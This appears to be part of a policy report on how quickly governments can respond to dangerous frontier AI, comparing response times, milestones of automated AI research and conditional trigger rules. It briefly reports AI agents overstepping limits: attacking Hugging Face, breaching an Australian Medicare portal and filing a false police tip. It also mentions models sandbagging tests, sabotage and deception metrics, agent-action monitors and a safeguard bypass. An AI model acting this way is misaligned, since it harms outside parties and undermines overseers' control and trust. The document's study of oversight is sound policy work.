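| Bureau files the finished text, November 16, 2026 | 3 days |
| Bureau drops an earlier AI chip rule and promises a replacement, May 13, 2025 | 18 months |
| Bureau begins its current series of chip controls, October 2022 | 49 months |
| Bureau advises that cloud computing falls outside export controls, January 2009 | Almost 18 years |

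The 2009 date comes from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, and the promise of a replacement comes from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The 2009 advice created the gap, but the gap did little harm before companies needed huge numbers of chips to train AI. Eighteen months is a cautious estimate of the response time, but four years is also defensible because the 2022 controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent chips abroad. The interim procedure saved the time a comment period would have taken, but officials still had to decide what they wanted and draft the rule.

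The Bureau of Industry and Security could skip prior comment because Congress had allowed this in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It cited the same permission in another rule that month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Quick rules can also be fragile. In September 2025, the bureau published an interim final rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. It suspended that rule after about six weeks, and the 2026 rule extends the suspension until January 2027.

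The bureau moved even faster when it was only restating an existing rule. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies. That requirement dated from November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

The chip rule is binding and directly affects frontier AI, though it relies on a power to control exports. It can limit the computing power available to developers in China, but it does not govern what a US company does with a new model in its own data centres.

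### Emergencies outside AI

Governments have responded much faster to some other emergencies. In most of the cases below, officials used a power they already had.

| Event | Binding action | Days | Did the power exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, October 29, 2018 | US aviation regulator orders changes to pilots' instructions, November 7 | 9 | Yes |
| Second 737 MAX crashes in Ethiopia, March 10, 2019 | The regulator grounds the aircraft, March 13 | 3 | Yes |
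| Lehman Brothers goes bankrupt, September 15, 2008 | President signs the bank rescue law, October 3 | 18 | No, the law created it |
| US declares a COVID-19 health emergency, January 31, 2020 | Interim final rule relaxes Medicare and Medicaid requirements, April 6 | 66 | Yes |
| President announces a workplace vaccination rule, September 9, 2021 | OSHA publishes it, November 5 | 57 | Doubtful; the Supreme Court blocked the rule |

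The 737 MAX case shows that an existing power lets officials act quickly, but that they can misuse the time it saves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed a binding requirement nine days after the first crash, but the requirement was inadequate, and a second aircraft crashed four months later. On March 12, after China and the European Union had grounded the aircraft, the FAA said it had no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, 135 days after the first crash, when new evidence linked the two crashes.

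The grounding then lasted 20 months while Boeing corrected the design and regulators checked the work. The FAA could stop the flights in March 2019 before it knew the right solution. Federal law gives no agency a comparable power over frontier models, although Anthropic and others want Congress to grant that power.

The bank rescue is the best evidence that a legislature can create a new power in a hurry. The Treasury sent Congress a short draft on September 20, 2008. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on September 29, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed an amended bill, which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks it decided to buy shares in banks instead, which the broadly worded law allowed.

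Congress could act this fast because of two conditions that an AI emergency might lack. First, members could see losses growing while they argued, whereas a dangerous development inside an AI company might produce no public sign. Second, the law mainly offered banks money. Congress did not impose stricter rules on them until Dodd-Frank, almost two years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

Courts can block an urgent rule if its legal basis is weak. OSHA used a statute that allows emergency standards to require large employers to make staff get vaccinated or take regular tests. The Supreme Court blocked the rule 69 days after publication because it found that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover frontier models would run the same risk.

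### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that appeared in April 2026, put pressure on governments to act quickly on frontier AI. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order told agencies to strengthen the government's own cyber defences and help state and local authorities use AI to strengthen theirs. It also gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order created no new crime, but it directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases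 in which people use AI for illegal hacking.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the president was due to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House adviser David Sacks raised concerns. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had also objected. The final order has a voluntary 30-day review period. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer one would slow their releases.

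The objections delayed the order by only 12 days, but they narrowed it. California's legislature had similarly given up the demanding parts of SB 1047 to pass SB 53 quickly.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the auditor deadline

The second event came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Because the attack affected another business, OpenAI could no longer treat it as an internal research problem. METR investigated the incident, and members of Congress proposed legislation such as the AI Kill Switch Act, but neither an investigation nor a pending bill obliges a developer to do anything.

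On September 29 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The president also signed an executive order that day that bound federal agencies, but its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

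The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
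| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which would check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The planned controls address the kind of failure that occurred in July. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still be months away from an audit.

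The European Commission already had a law to enforce, the AI Act. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, days or weeks after the incident. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own, how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These could lead to fines or limits on selling a model in the EU. However, some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the testing in which the agents misbehaved, so the Commission may have less power than it needs.

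### The 2026 record, with its legal force

The table counts the days from each event to each action. A model or an attack can have several dates, such as when it becomes known inside the company and when the company announces it, so the table counts the first two events from both the last and the first day of the month. The counts don't adjust for any delay before officials learned of an event.

| Event | Action | Days | Legal force |
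|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Executive Order 14409, June 2 | 33–62 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Deadline for the framework on work before release, August 1 | 93–122 | Voluntary |
| Hugging Face incident, July | White House Accord, September 29 | 60–90 | Voluntary |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Commission questions the companies, by mid-October | At most about 106 | Inquiry under a binding law |
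| Hugging Face incident, July | Commission's formal investigations, planned for December | At least 126 | Could lead to binding decisions |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Deadline for hiring auditors, December 31 | 153–183 | Voluntary |
| Bureau drops its earlier chip rule, May 2025 | Chip rule takes effect, November 19, 2026 | 555 | Binding |

The White House took one to three months to produce each of its main responses, compared with four months for China's generative AI measures, the quickest binding rule in the earlier comparison. But none of the federal responses to Mythos or the July incident had placed a binding duty on a US frontier developer by early December, so the response time for both events, as defined here, is still increasing.

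Voluntary measures can still matter. A company that hires a competent auditor in December has changed its practice sooner than almost any new rule could have forced it to. A government could also turn the promises into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. But a company can withdraw its promise, or interpret it narrowly, just when keeping it becomes expensive.

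It is unclear from the record how much of this pattern comes from the law and how much from politics. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. An administration that wanted binding rules might have used existing statutes more aggressively, and perhaps lost in court as OSHA did. It would still have needed Congress to grant a general power to stop a dangerous model.

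Seven entries about three problems are too few for an average, and some of the links are uncertain. The executive order may have been in preparation before Mythos appeared, and the wider debate about AI that summer probably contributed to the accord along with the July incident. The table also makes governments look quicker than they are, because it leaves out incidents that officials ignored, which have no end date.

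The sample could also understate how fast governments can act, because neither event caused as much harm as a plane crash or a banking collapse. Congress might well act within weeks of a disaster on that scale. But if a development is dangerous because nobody could reverse it, even a response within days would be too late if it waited for visible disaster.

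## Can any milestone of automated research give enough warning?

The US aviation regulator could ground the 737 MAX within days partly because nobody can overlook a plane crash. Automated research has no equivalent event, so a government would have to decide in advance what to watch for. It could choose from three kinds of milestone: what models can do in tests, how much of a company's research they carry out, and whether models have started to improve faster as a result.

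AI models should normally pass tests of research skill first, then do research inside companies, and then speed that research up. A company has little reason to hand research to a model that fails the tests, and AI cannot speed up the research before it does some of it. Tests should therefore give the longest warning, but a high score may not mean that anything inside a company will change. Faster progress is much better evidence, but it comes last, when much of the warning time has gone.

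### What models can do in tests

METR's time horizon is the best-known example. Anyone can see the result for a public model, usually one to four weeks after its release. If a company keeps a model to itself, the public may not see a result for months. A few outsiders see more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw private information about how the companies used them. But METR can get this access only if the companies consent.

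Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list tests closer to research, in which models run machine-learning experiments or reproduce published papers. They rate these tests as easy to run and not very sensitive, though a company could leave out weak results. They think scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves several projects at once, and few tests require a model to choose which idea is worth pursuing. Some tasks come from public sources and may be in the training data, which would inflate scores. Models can also recognise tests and may perform below their ability, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

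A test also stops being useful once AI systems reach its ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the ceiling fifteen months later. A legislature that took the 20% score as its signal to act might still have been negotiating the law by then.

Pretraining loss is a newer measure that is available before anyone can test the finished model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI published the loss of its successive models in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An unusually low loss might give some extra warning, because a company knows it before the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches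 the model to write code or solve science problems. But the loss leaves out everything the model gains in that second stage, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

### How much research the models do

The most detailed public example of a use measure is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% figure for August mentioned earlier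 comes from this index. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The company published the August figure 17 to 47 days later, depending on which day of August one counts from. That is quick, but the company published the much lower February figure at the same time, so outsiders learned that the share was rising only after it had risen for six months. A government that wanted to know when AI began to lead 5% of the work would probably have found out months late.

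The index could mislead in either direction. Claude models did both the investigating and the grading, and they may share the same blind spots. The index also depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between collaborating and leading. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the underlying worry as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The index could rise because AI led more routine work while people still made all of those decisions, or hardly move when a company handed AI a few important ones.

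Companies also ask their staff how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and asked for a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative, an error that could matter only in a very small survey. By October the company had an even less rigorous measure, Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji.

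Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will join a comparison group that has to work without it. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials of how much AI speeds up developers had become unreliable for this reason.

Even if a survey measured researchers' productivity gains perfectly, people would still disagree about how much those gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that AI assistance would double overall progress only if it raised productivity about ten times as much as the company was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the necessary speedup of researchers' work at about five times, or about eight according to the AI Futures Project's model. A fourfold speedup is therefore a tenth of what is needed by Anthropic's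 estimate and four-fifths by Redwood's. Cotra's later estimate of four to nine times is much closer to Redwood's.

### Whether progress has sped up

Effect measures address the question governments care about most. Anthropic's safety policy uses one to set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra explains, the company reaches this threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

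Such measures come late partly because a change of pace takes months to stand out from the error in individual scores. Suppose a company's score on a capability index normally rises 15 points a year, and the pace doubles to 30. After three months, its score is less than four points above the old trend. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a four-point lead could easily be an error in a single score. After six months the lead is 7.5 points, which is more than the width of that range. Testing many models shortens the wait, but an analyst still needs several results from after the change.

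The actual delays have been longer. Epoch AI dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, using data that run to at least November 2025, 19 months later. METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, about 13 months after the faster period it measured began.

The choice of starting date can also decide whether a threshold has been crossed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, the factor was 4.28. A rule that applied at a factor of two would have been triggered only with the later starting date.

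Finally, faster progress may have nothing to do with automated research. Epoch AI attributes the 2024 acceleration, for example, to reasoning models. Anthropic's second condition would exclude a case like that, but deciding whether the condition holds requires evidence from inside the company. Even that evidence may be inconclusive, since METR found several plausible interpretations of much of what Anthropic showed it.

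### When officials find out

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show that officials may not learn for months what an AI agent has done, even when it has affected somebody outside the company. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September, 63 to 121 days later. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

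"Detecting and reporting" involves two delays, and a legal deadline, such as SB 53's 15 days, usually shortens only the delay in reporting. If a company takes two months to notice what its agent did, the countdown to the deadline starts two months late.

An internal milestone is even easier to miss, because there is no victim to report it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

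METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. The public learned this on November 5, 113 days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm in this case.

Secrecy explains only part of the disagreement. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, reading METR's public findings, thought the company had already met it. When the best estimate is so close to the threshold, two honest readers can disagree about whether it has been met, and a government would have to resolve that disagreement before it could act.

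### Which measures companies could publish, and which they do

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. The table shows how feasible they consider each one.

| Metric | What it records | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Scores on tasks that resemble AI research | High |
| Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate |
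| Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage that the company's monitors catch | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Cheating, sabotage or deception in tests | High |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much time they think it saves | High |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Low to moderate |
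| Researchers' time | Time spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | Moderate |
| Defects | Errors in AI's work, and when staff found them | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing power | How the company divides it among research activities | Fairly high |
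| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Fairly high |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Fairly high |

The easiest measures to collect are mostly indirect. Capital share, for example, could rise because AI had replaced researchers or because chips had become more expensive. Measuring AI's role in high-stakes decisions would show more directly whether people still run the research, but companies' reports of that role are subjective and reveal their strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. They would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and defects in its work also increased than if only one of these happened.

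They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts more weight on publication. It wants companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require transparency about how companies manage those risks, how they intend their models to behave and what incidents occur. To help the government understand all this, IFP proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, at least $84 million a year.

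Confidential reporting would be enough to shorten the observation lag, but IFP has a good reason to want more. It notes that as of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a speedup and Epoch AI's did not. Officials who saw only one company's figures might not have known that the results conflicted.

Companies and research groups already publish some measures.

| Measure | Kind | Publisher | When published | Delay |
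|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Test | METR | As METR measures new models | About 1–4 weeks after release |
| AI's share of research work | Use | Anthropic | Snapshot, September 2026 | 17–47 days |
| How company computing power is divided | Use | Anthropic | Snapshot, September 2026 | 59–66 days |
| Agents' success on real research tasks | Use | OpenAI | September and November 2026 | 18–48 days for the November figures |
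| Change in Anthropic's pace of progress | Effect | METR | November 2026 | About 13 months from the start of the faster period |
| Change in the best score on Epoch's index | Effect | Epoch AI | Occasional analyses | At least 19 months for the 2024 acceleration |

Anthropic's September release also covered oversight of its agents. In August, a system that checks the agents' actions before they are carried out blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers computing power among the easiest inputs to verify. If so, how a company divides its computing power would be a useful check on the other measures, although the company could still label a research project as something else.

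How often a company publishes its figures would matter as much as how quickly it prepares them. If it reported every six months and took a month to prepare each report, the latest published figures could be seven months old. A measure that doubled every four months would by then be about 3.4 times its published value.

### Where a trigger has to sit

IFP asks how long policymakers would actually have to decide if capabilities kept growing exponentially. The answer depends on how fast the measure grows and how long the response takes. Suppose the measure doubles every d months and the response takes L months, including the observation lag. The measure then doubles L/d times before the rule changes what companies do. If the rule must be in force by the time the measure reaches a dangerous level, the trigger has to sit at or below this share of that level:

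2^(−L/d)

If the level doubles every four months, an 18-month response leaves time for four and a half doublings, so the trigger must be set at about 4% of the dangerous level. A three-month response leaves time for three-quarters of a doubling, so the trigger can be set at about 60%.

| Response time | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
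| 3 months | 35% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 13% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 13% | 30% |
| 18 months | 0.2% | 4% | 17% |
| 24 months | 0.02% | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If officials need 18 months to respond, they would have to start when a model reaches about seven hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. If they need three months, they could wait until a model reaches about 95 hours. But METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours, so with its current tasks nobody could tell when a model had reached that point.

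An error in the measure would make the warning come too early or too late. METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months if they double every four months. A government could allow for this by setting the trigger even lower. Observation lag also requires a lower trigger, and an extra four months of lag would halve the level at which it had to be set.

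The most dangerous error is to assume that the doubling time will stay the same. Suppose officials set the trigger at 4% for an 18-month response, and the doubling time falls from four months to two on the day the measure reaches 4%. The remaining four and a half doublings then take nine months, so the rule arrives nine months late. To be on time, officials would have had to set the trigger at 0.2%. Automated research is a reason to expect the doubling time to shorten, so a trigger for it needs a larger margin than one for a steady trend.

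The formula suits measures that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon. A share of research work cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, but it can grow very fast before then. The share of Anthropic's research that AI led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is at least 4.7 doublings, or one about every five and a half weeks. Six months' warning of the 26% figure would have required a trigger below 1%, a level at which AI-led work might have looked too small to matter.

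### Why early triggers bring more false alarms

An early trigger leaves more time for the forecast behind it to go wrong. The trend may flatten, or high scores may not carry over to real research. If each doubling brought a 20% chance that growth stops for good, about 15% of alarms would be false with a trigger three-quarters of a doubling below the dangerous level, and about 63% with a trigger four and a half doublings below it. The 20% is invented, but under any constant risk of stalling, earlier triggers produce a larger share of false alarms.

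Early triggers also catch more developers. If the leading company's measure doubles every four months, a rival 18 months behind is at about 4% of the leader's level. A trigger set at 4% of the dangerous level would therefore catch every developer less than 18 months behind by the time the leader reached that level, including some that might never build a dangerous model.

How much this matters depends on what the trigger sets off. If it only requires extra reporting, a government can tolerate several false alarms for each real one. If it stops a company from training its next model, even one false alarm could cost a great deal and make officials reluctant to act on the next alarm. A 4% trigger therefore seems reasonable for requiring extra reporting but very hard to defend for stopping training.

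### Setting milestones against response routes

The warning each kind of milestone gives depends on how long before the end point it occurs, which nobody knows. The comparison below assumes that, at today's pace, a test milestone occurs 18 months before the end point and officials learn of it one month later, which would leave them 17 months. It assumes that a use milestone occurs 12 months before and officials learn of it after two months, which would leave 10, and that an effect milestone occurs six months before and they learn of it after four, which would leave two. The assumed lags roughly match recent ones for public tests, for Anthropic's index and for METR's review of the July models, but METR and Epoch AI have taken much longer to detect some accelerations.

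If progress runs twice as fast from the day of the milestone, the gaps shrink to nine, six and three months. The observation lags stay the same, because companies and evaluators still need as much time to prepare their reports. Officials then have eight months after they learn of a test milestone and four after they learn of a use milestone. They learn of an effect milestone a month after the end point.

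The comparison also assumes that officials start at once, the rule covers the right thing, companies comply on the first day and no court blocks the rule. The two quickest routes work only if officials already have the legal power to act, and US officials still lack the power to stop a dangerous frontier model.

On these assumptions, a new state law is in time only if officials act on a test and progress does not speed up. Routes slower than a state law are late in every case. An effect milestone leaves only enough time for officials to use a power they already hold or, with no time to spare, to issue an urgent rule. Instant reporting would help most with effect milestones, adding four months. That would be enough for an urgent rule even if progress were twice as fast, but a state law would still be at least six months late.

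The first figure in each cell is the number of months to spare at today's pace, and the second is the number at twice that pace. A minus sign means the rule is late.

| Response route and assumed duration | Test milestone | Use milestone | Effect milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing power, 1 month | 16 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 1 / −2 |
| Urgent rule under an existing power, 2 months | 15 / 6 | 8 / 2 | 0 / −3 |
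| New US state law, 12 months (as fast as SB 53) | 5 / −4 | −2 / −8 | −10 / −13 |
| Ordinary US rule including drafting, or average EU law to signature, 24 months | −7 / −16 | −14 / −20 | −22 / −25 |
| New international agreement, 31 months (the fastest recorded time for each stage) | −14 / −23 | −21 / −27 | −29 / −32 |

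## How would rules agreed in advance shorten the response?

Officials who already hold a suitable legal power can act within days or weeks, whereas a new law or rule usually takes a year or more. A government can therefore respond faster if lawmakers agree on a conditional rule before any warning comes. Such a rule applies only once its trigger, a condition stated in the rule, has occurred. Some writers call these rules if-then commitments.

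Lawmakers still have to do all the usual work on a conditional rule. They do most of it earlier, when they know less about the danger but have more time.

### The parts of a conditional rule

A conditional rule has a trigger, a way of measuring it, a decision-maker, a consequence and an ending. In a hypothetical law on automated research, the trigger might be that AI systems lead more than half of a developer's research. The company would measure this every month, using an index like the one Anthropic published in September 2026, and an outside auditor would check the grading. An agency would have 30 days to decide whether the company had met the trigger. If it had, outside evaluators would have to test each new model before the company used it for research. The testing requirement would end after two years unless the agency found that the reasons for it still held.

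| Part | Stage it shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deciding, because lawmakers have already settled what calls for action | Borderline cases |
| Measurement | Noticing and informing officials | Collecting and checking the data |
| Decision-maker | Deciding, because everyone knows whose job it is | Reviewing the evidence |
| Consequence | Writing, adopting and taking effect | Complying, and any court case |
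| Ending | None | Renewing or lifting the rule |

How quickly a rule takes effect depends heavily on who decides that it applies. A law can impose duties automatically as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold, but the duties will also begin when the measurement is plainly wrong. An official with discretion can catch such errors but may hesitate, as the US aviation regulator did for 135 days between the first 737 MAX crash and the grounding.

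The EU's AI Act combines an automatic threshold with official discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it faces stricter duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. Officials can still correct a mistake, but their delay does not postpone the duties indefinitely.

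How a restriction ends can affect whether officials impose it, though lawmakers may neglect this because it doesn't speed up the first response. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Officials who expect a restriction to last that long will probably want much stronger evidence before they impose it. A short expiry date reduces the harm a restriction does if the alarm proves false.

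### One rule made in two ways

The invented response described earlier took 24 months from the milestone to compliance. The table compares it with the conditional law above, assuming that the law was already in force when the milestone occurred and that companies had to report a crossing within 15 days. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Made from scratch (months) | Made by trigger (months) | Reason for the difference |
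|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff notice the change | 1 | 1 | None; the company measures monthly |
| Officials learn of it | 3 | 0.5 | Reporting deadline |
| Officials decide to act | 4 | 1 | 30-day limit |
| An agency writes and adopts a rule | 12 | 0 | The text already exists |
| The rule takes effect | 2 | 0 | It applies on the agency's decision |
| Companies comply | 2 | 1 | They have already found evaluators |
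| Total response time | 24 | 3.5 | |

Having the text of the rules ready accounts for 14 of the 20.5 months saved. The reporting deadline saves another 2.5 months, but an ordinary reporting law would save the same time without a trigger.

If the end point comes 18 months after the milestone, the rule made from scratch arrives six months late and the conditional rule arrives more than 14 months early. The conditional rule would still arrive in time if research ran up to about five times as fast (18 months / 3.5 months).

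A quick response also lets lawmakers set the trigger much closer to the dangerous level. For a measure that doubles every four months, a 24-month response requires a trigger at 1.6% of that level, while a 3.5-month response allows one at about 55%. If each doubling brings a 20% chance that growth stops for good, as assumed earlier, about 74% of alarms would be false with the low trigger and about 18% with the high one. So a conditional rule can be faster and less likely to restrict companies unnecessarily.

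The conditional rule could take longer than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. A company could challenge the agency's decision, and a judge who suspended the duty for six months would nearly triple the response time. Lawmakers also might not finish the law before the milestone. Suppose they need 24 months to pass it and the milestone comes in month 10. The law then takes effect in month 24, when its trigger has already been met, and companies comply around month 26. That is eight months sooner than if lawmakers had started at the milestone, but only because they started ten months earlier.

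### Legal forms in the United States

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already published a policy under which the company will add certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. Such a policy can work very quickly because the same company runs the tests, judges the results and adds the safeguards, but that company can also change which capabilities trigger them.

State law has begun to give these promises some force. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on safety frameworks and incident reports enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can still change the framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

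A legislature can write the trigger into a statute instead. The simplest trigger is a size threshold, which brings each new company under the law when it grows large enough. A fixed number can go out of date, but *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) describes two ways for Congress to avoid using one. Congress can let an agency extend a definition, as it did in pesticide law, where "pest" includes any organism the agency's head declares to be one. It can also tie the statute to an outside standard, including that standard's future versions. Federal law defines a drug partly by referring to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a guide to medicines, so a new edition can change what the law covers without a vote in Congress.

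When an agency uses a standard in its regulations, it has to name a particular version, then make another rule to adopt the next one. Congress, however, could tie the trigger for an AI rule to a test that a standards body keeps up to date. The trigger would then depend on that body doing its work on time, which Europe's standards bodies failed to do for high-risk AI.

A standing emergency power lets an official issue an order without writing a rule first. It suits surprises better than a fixed trigger does, because lawmakers don't have to predict exactly what will go wrong. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used something close to such a power over frontier models, although federal measures that year were mostly voluntary. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).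 Anthropic said the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. It had used an old power over exports, so cutting off public access to two frontier models had not required a new law. But that power was poorly suited to controlling automated research, because it would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models inside the company.

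Congress can also give an agency permission in advance to issue interim final rules, as it did for export controls. This saves less time than a trigger, because officials still have to decide what the rule should say and write it. An agency could save more time by drafting rules for likely emergencies in advance.

An agency can make rules often when each one makes a small change to a familiar scheme. Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of an agency that relied on the good cause exception for decades to limit the volume of certain farm products week by week, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator might update a threshold almost as routinely, but it would first need a scheme that the threshold fits into.

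### The European Commission's power to change thresholds

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends technical parts of a law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of feedback. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

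The fixed steps therefore take about four to seven months, plus the time the Commission needs for drafting. At the fast end, that is similar to the time China took to make its generative AI measures. It is far quicker than the EU's 24-month average for a new law, but still long enough for each leading developer to release one or two frontier models.

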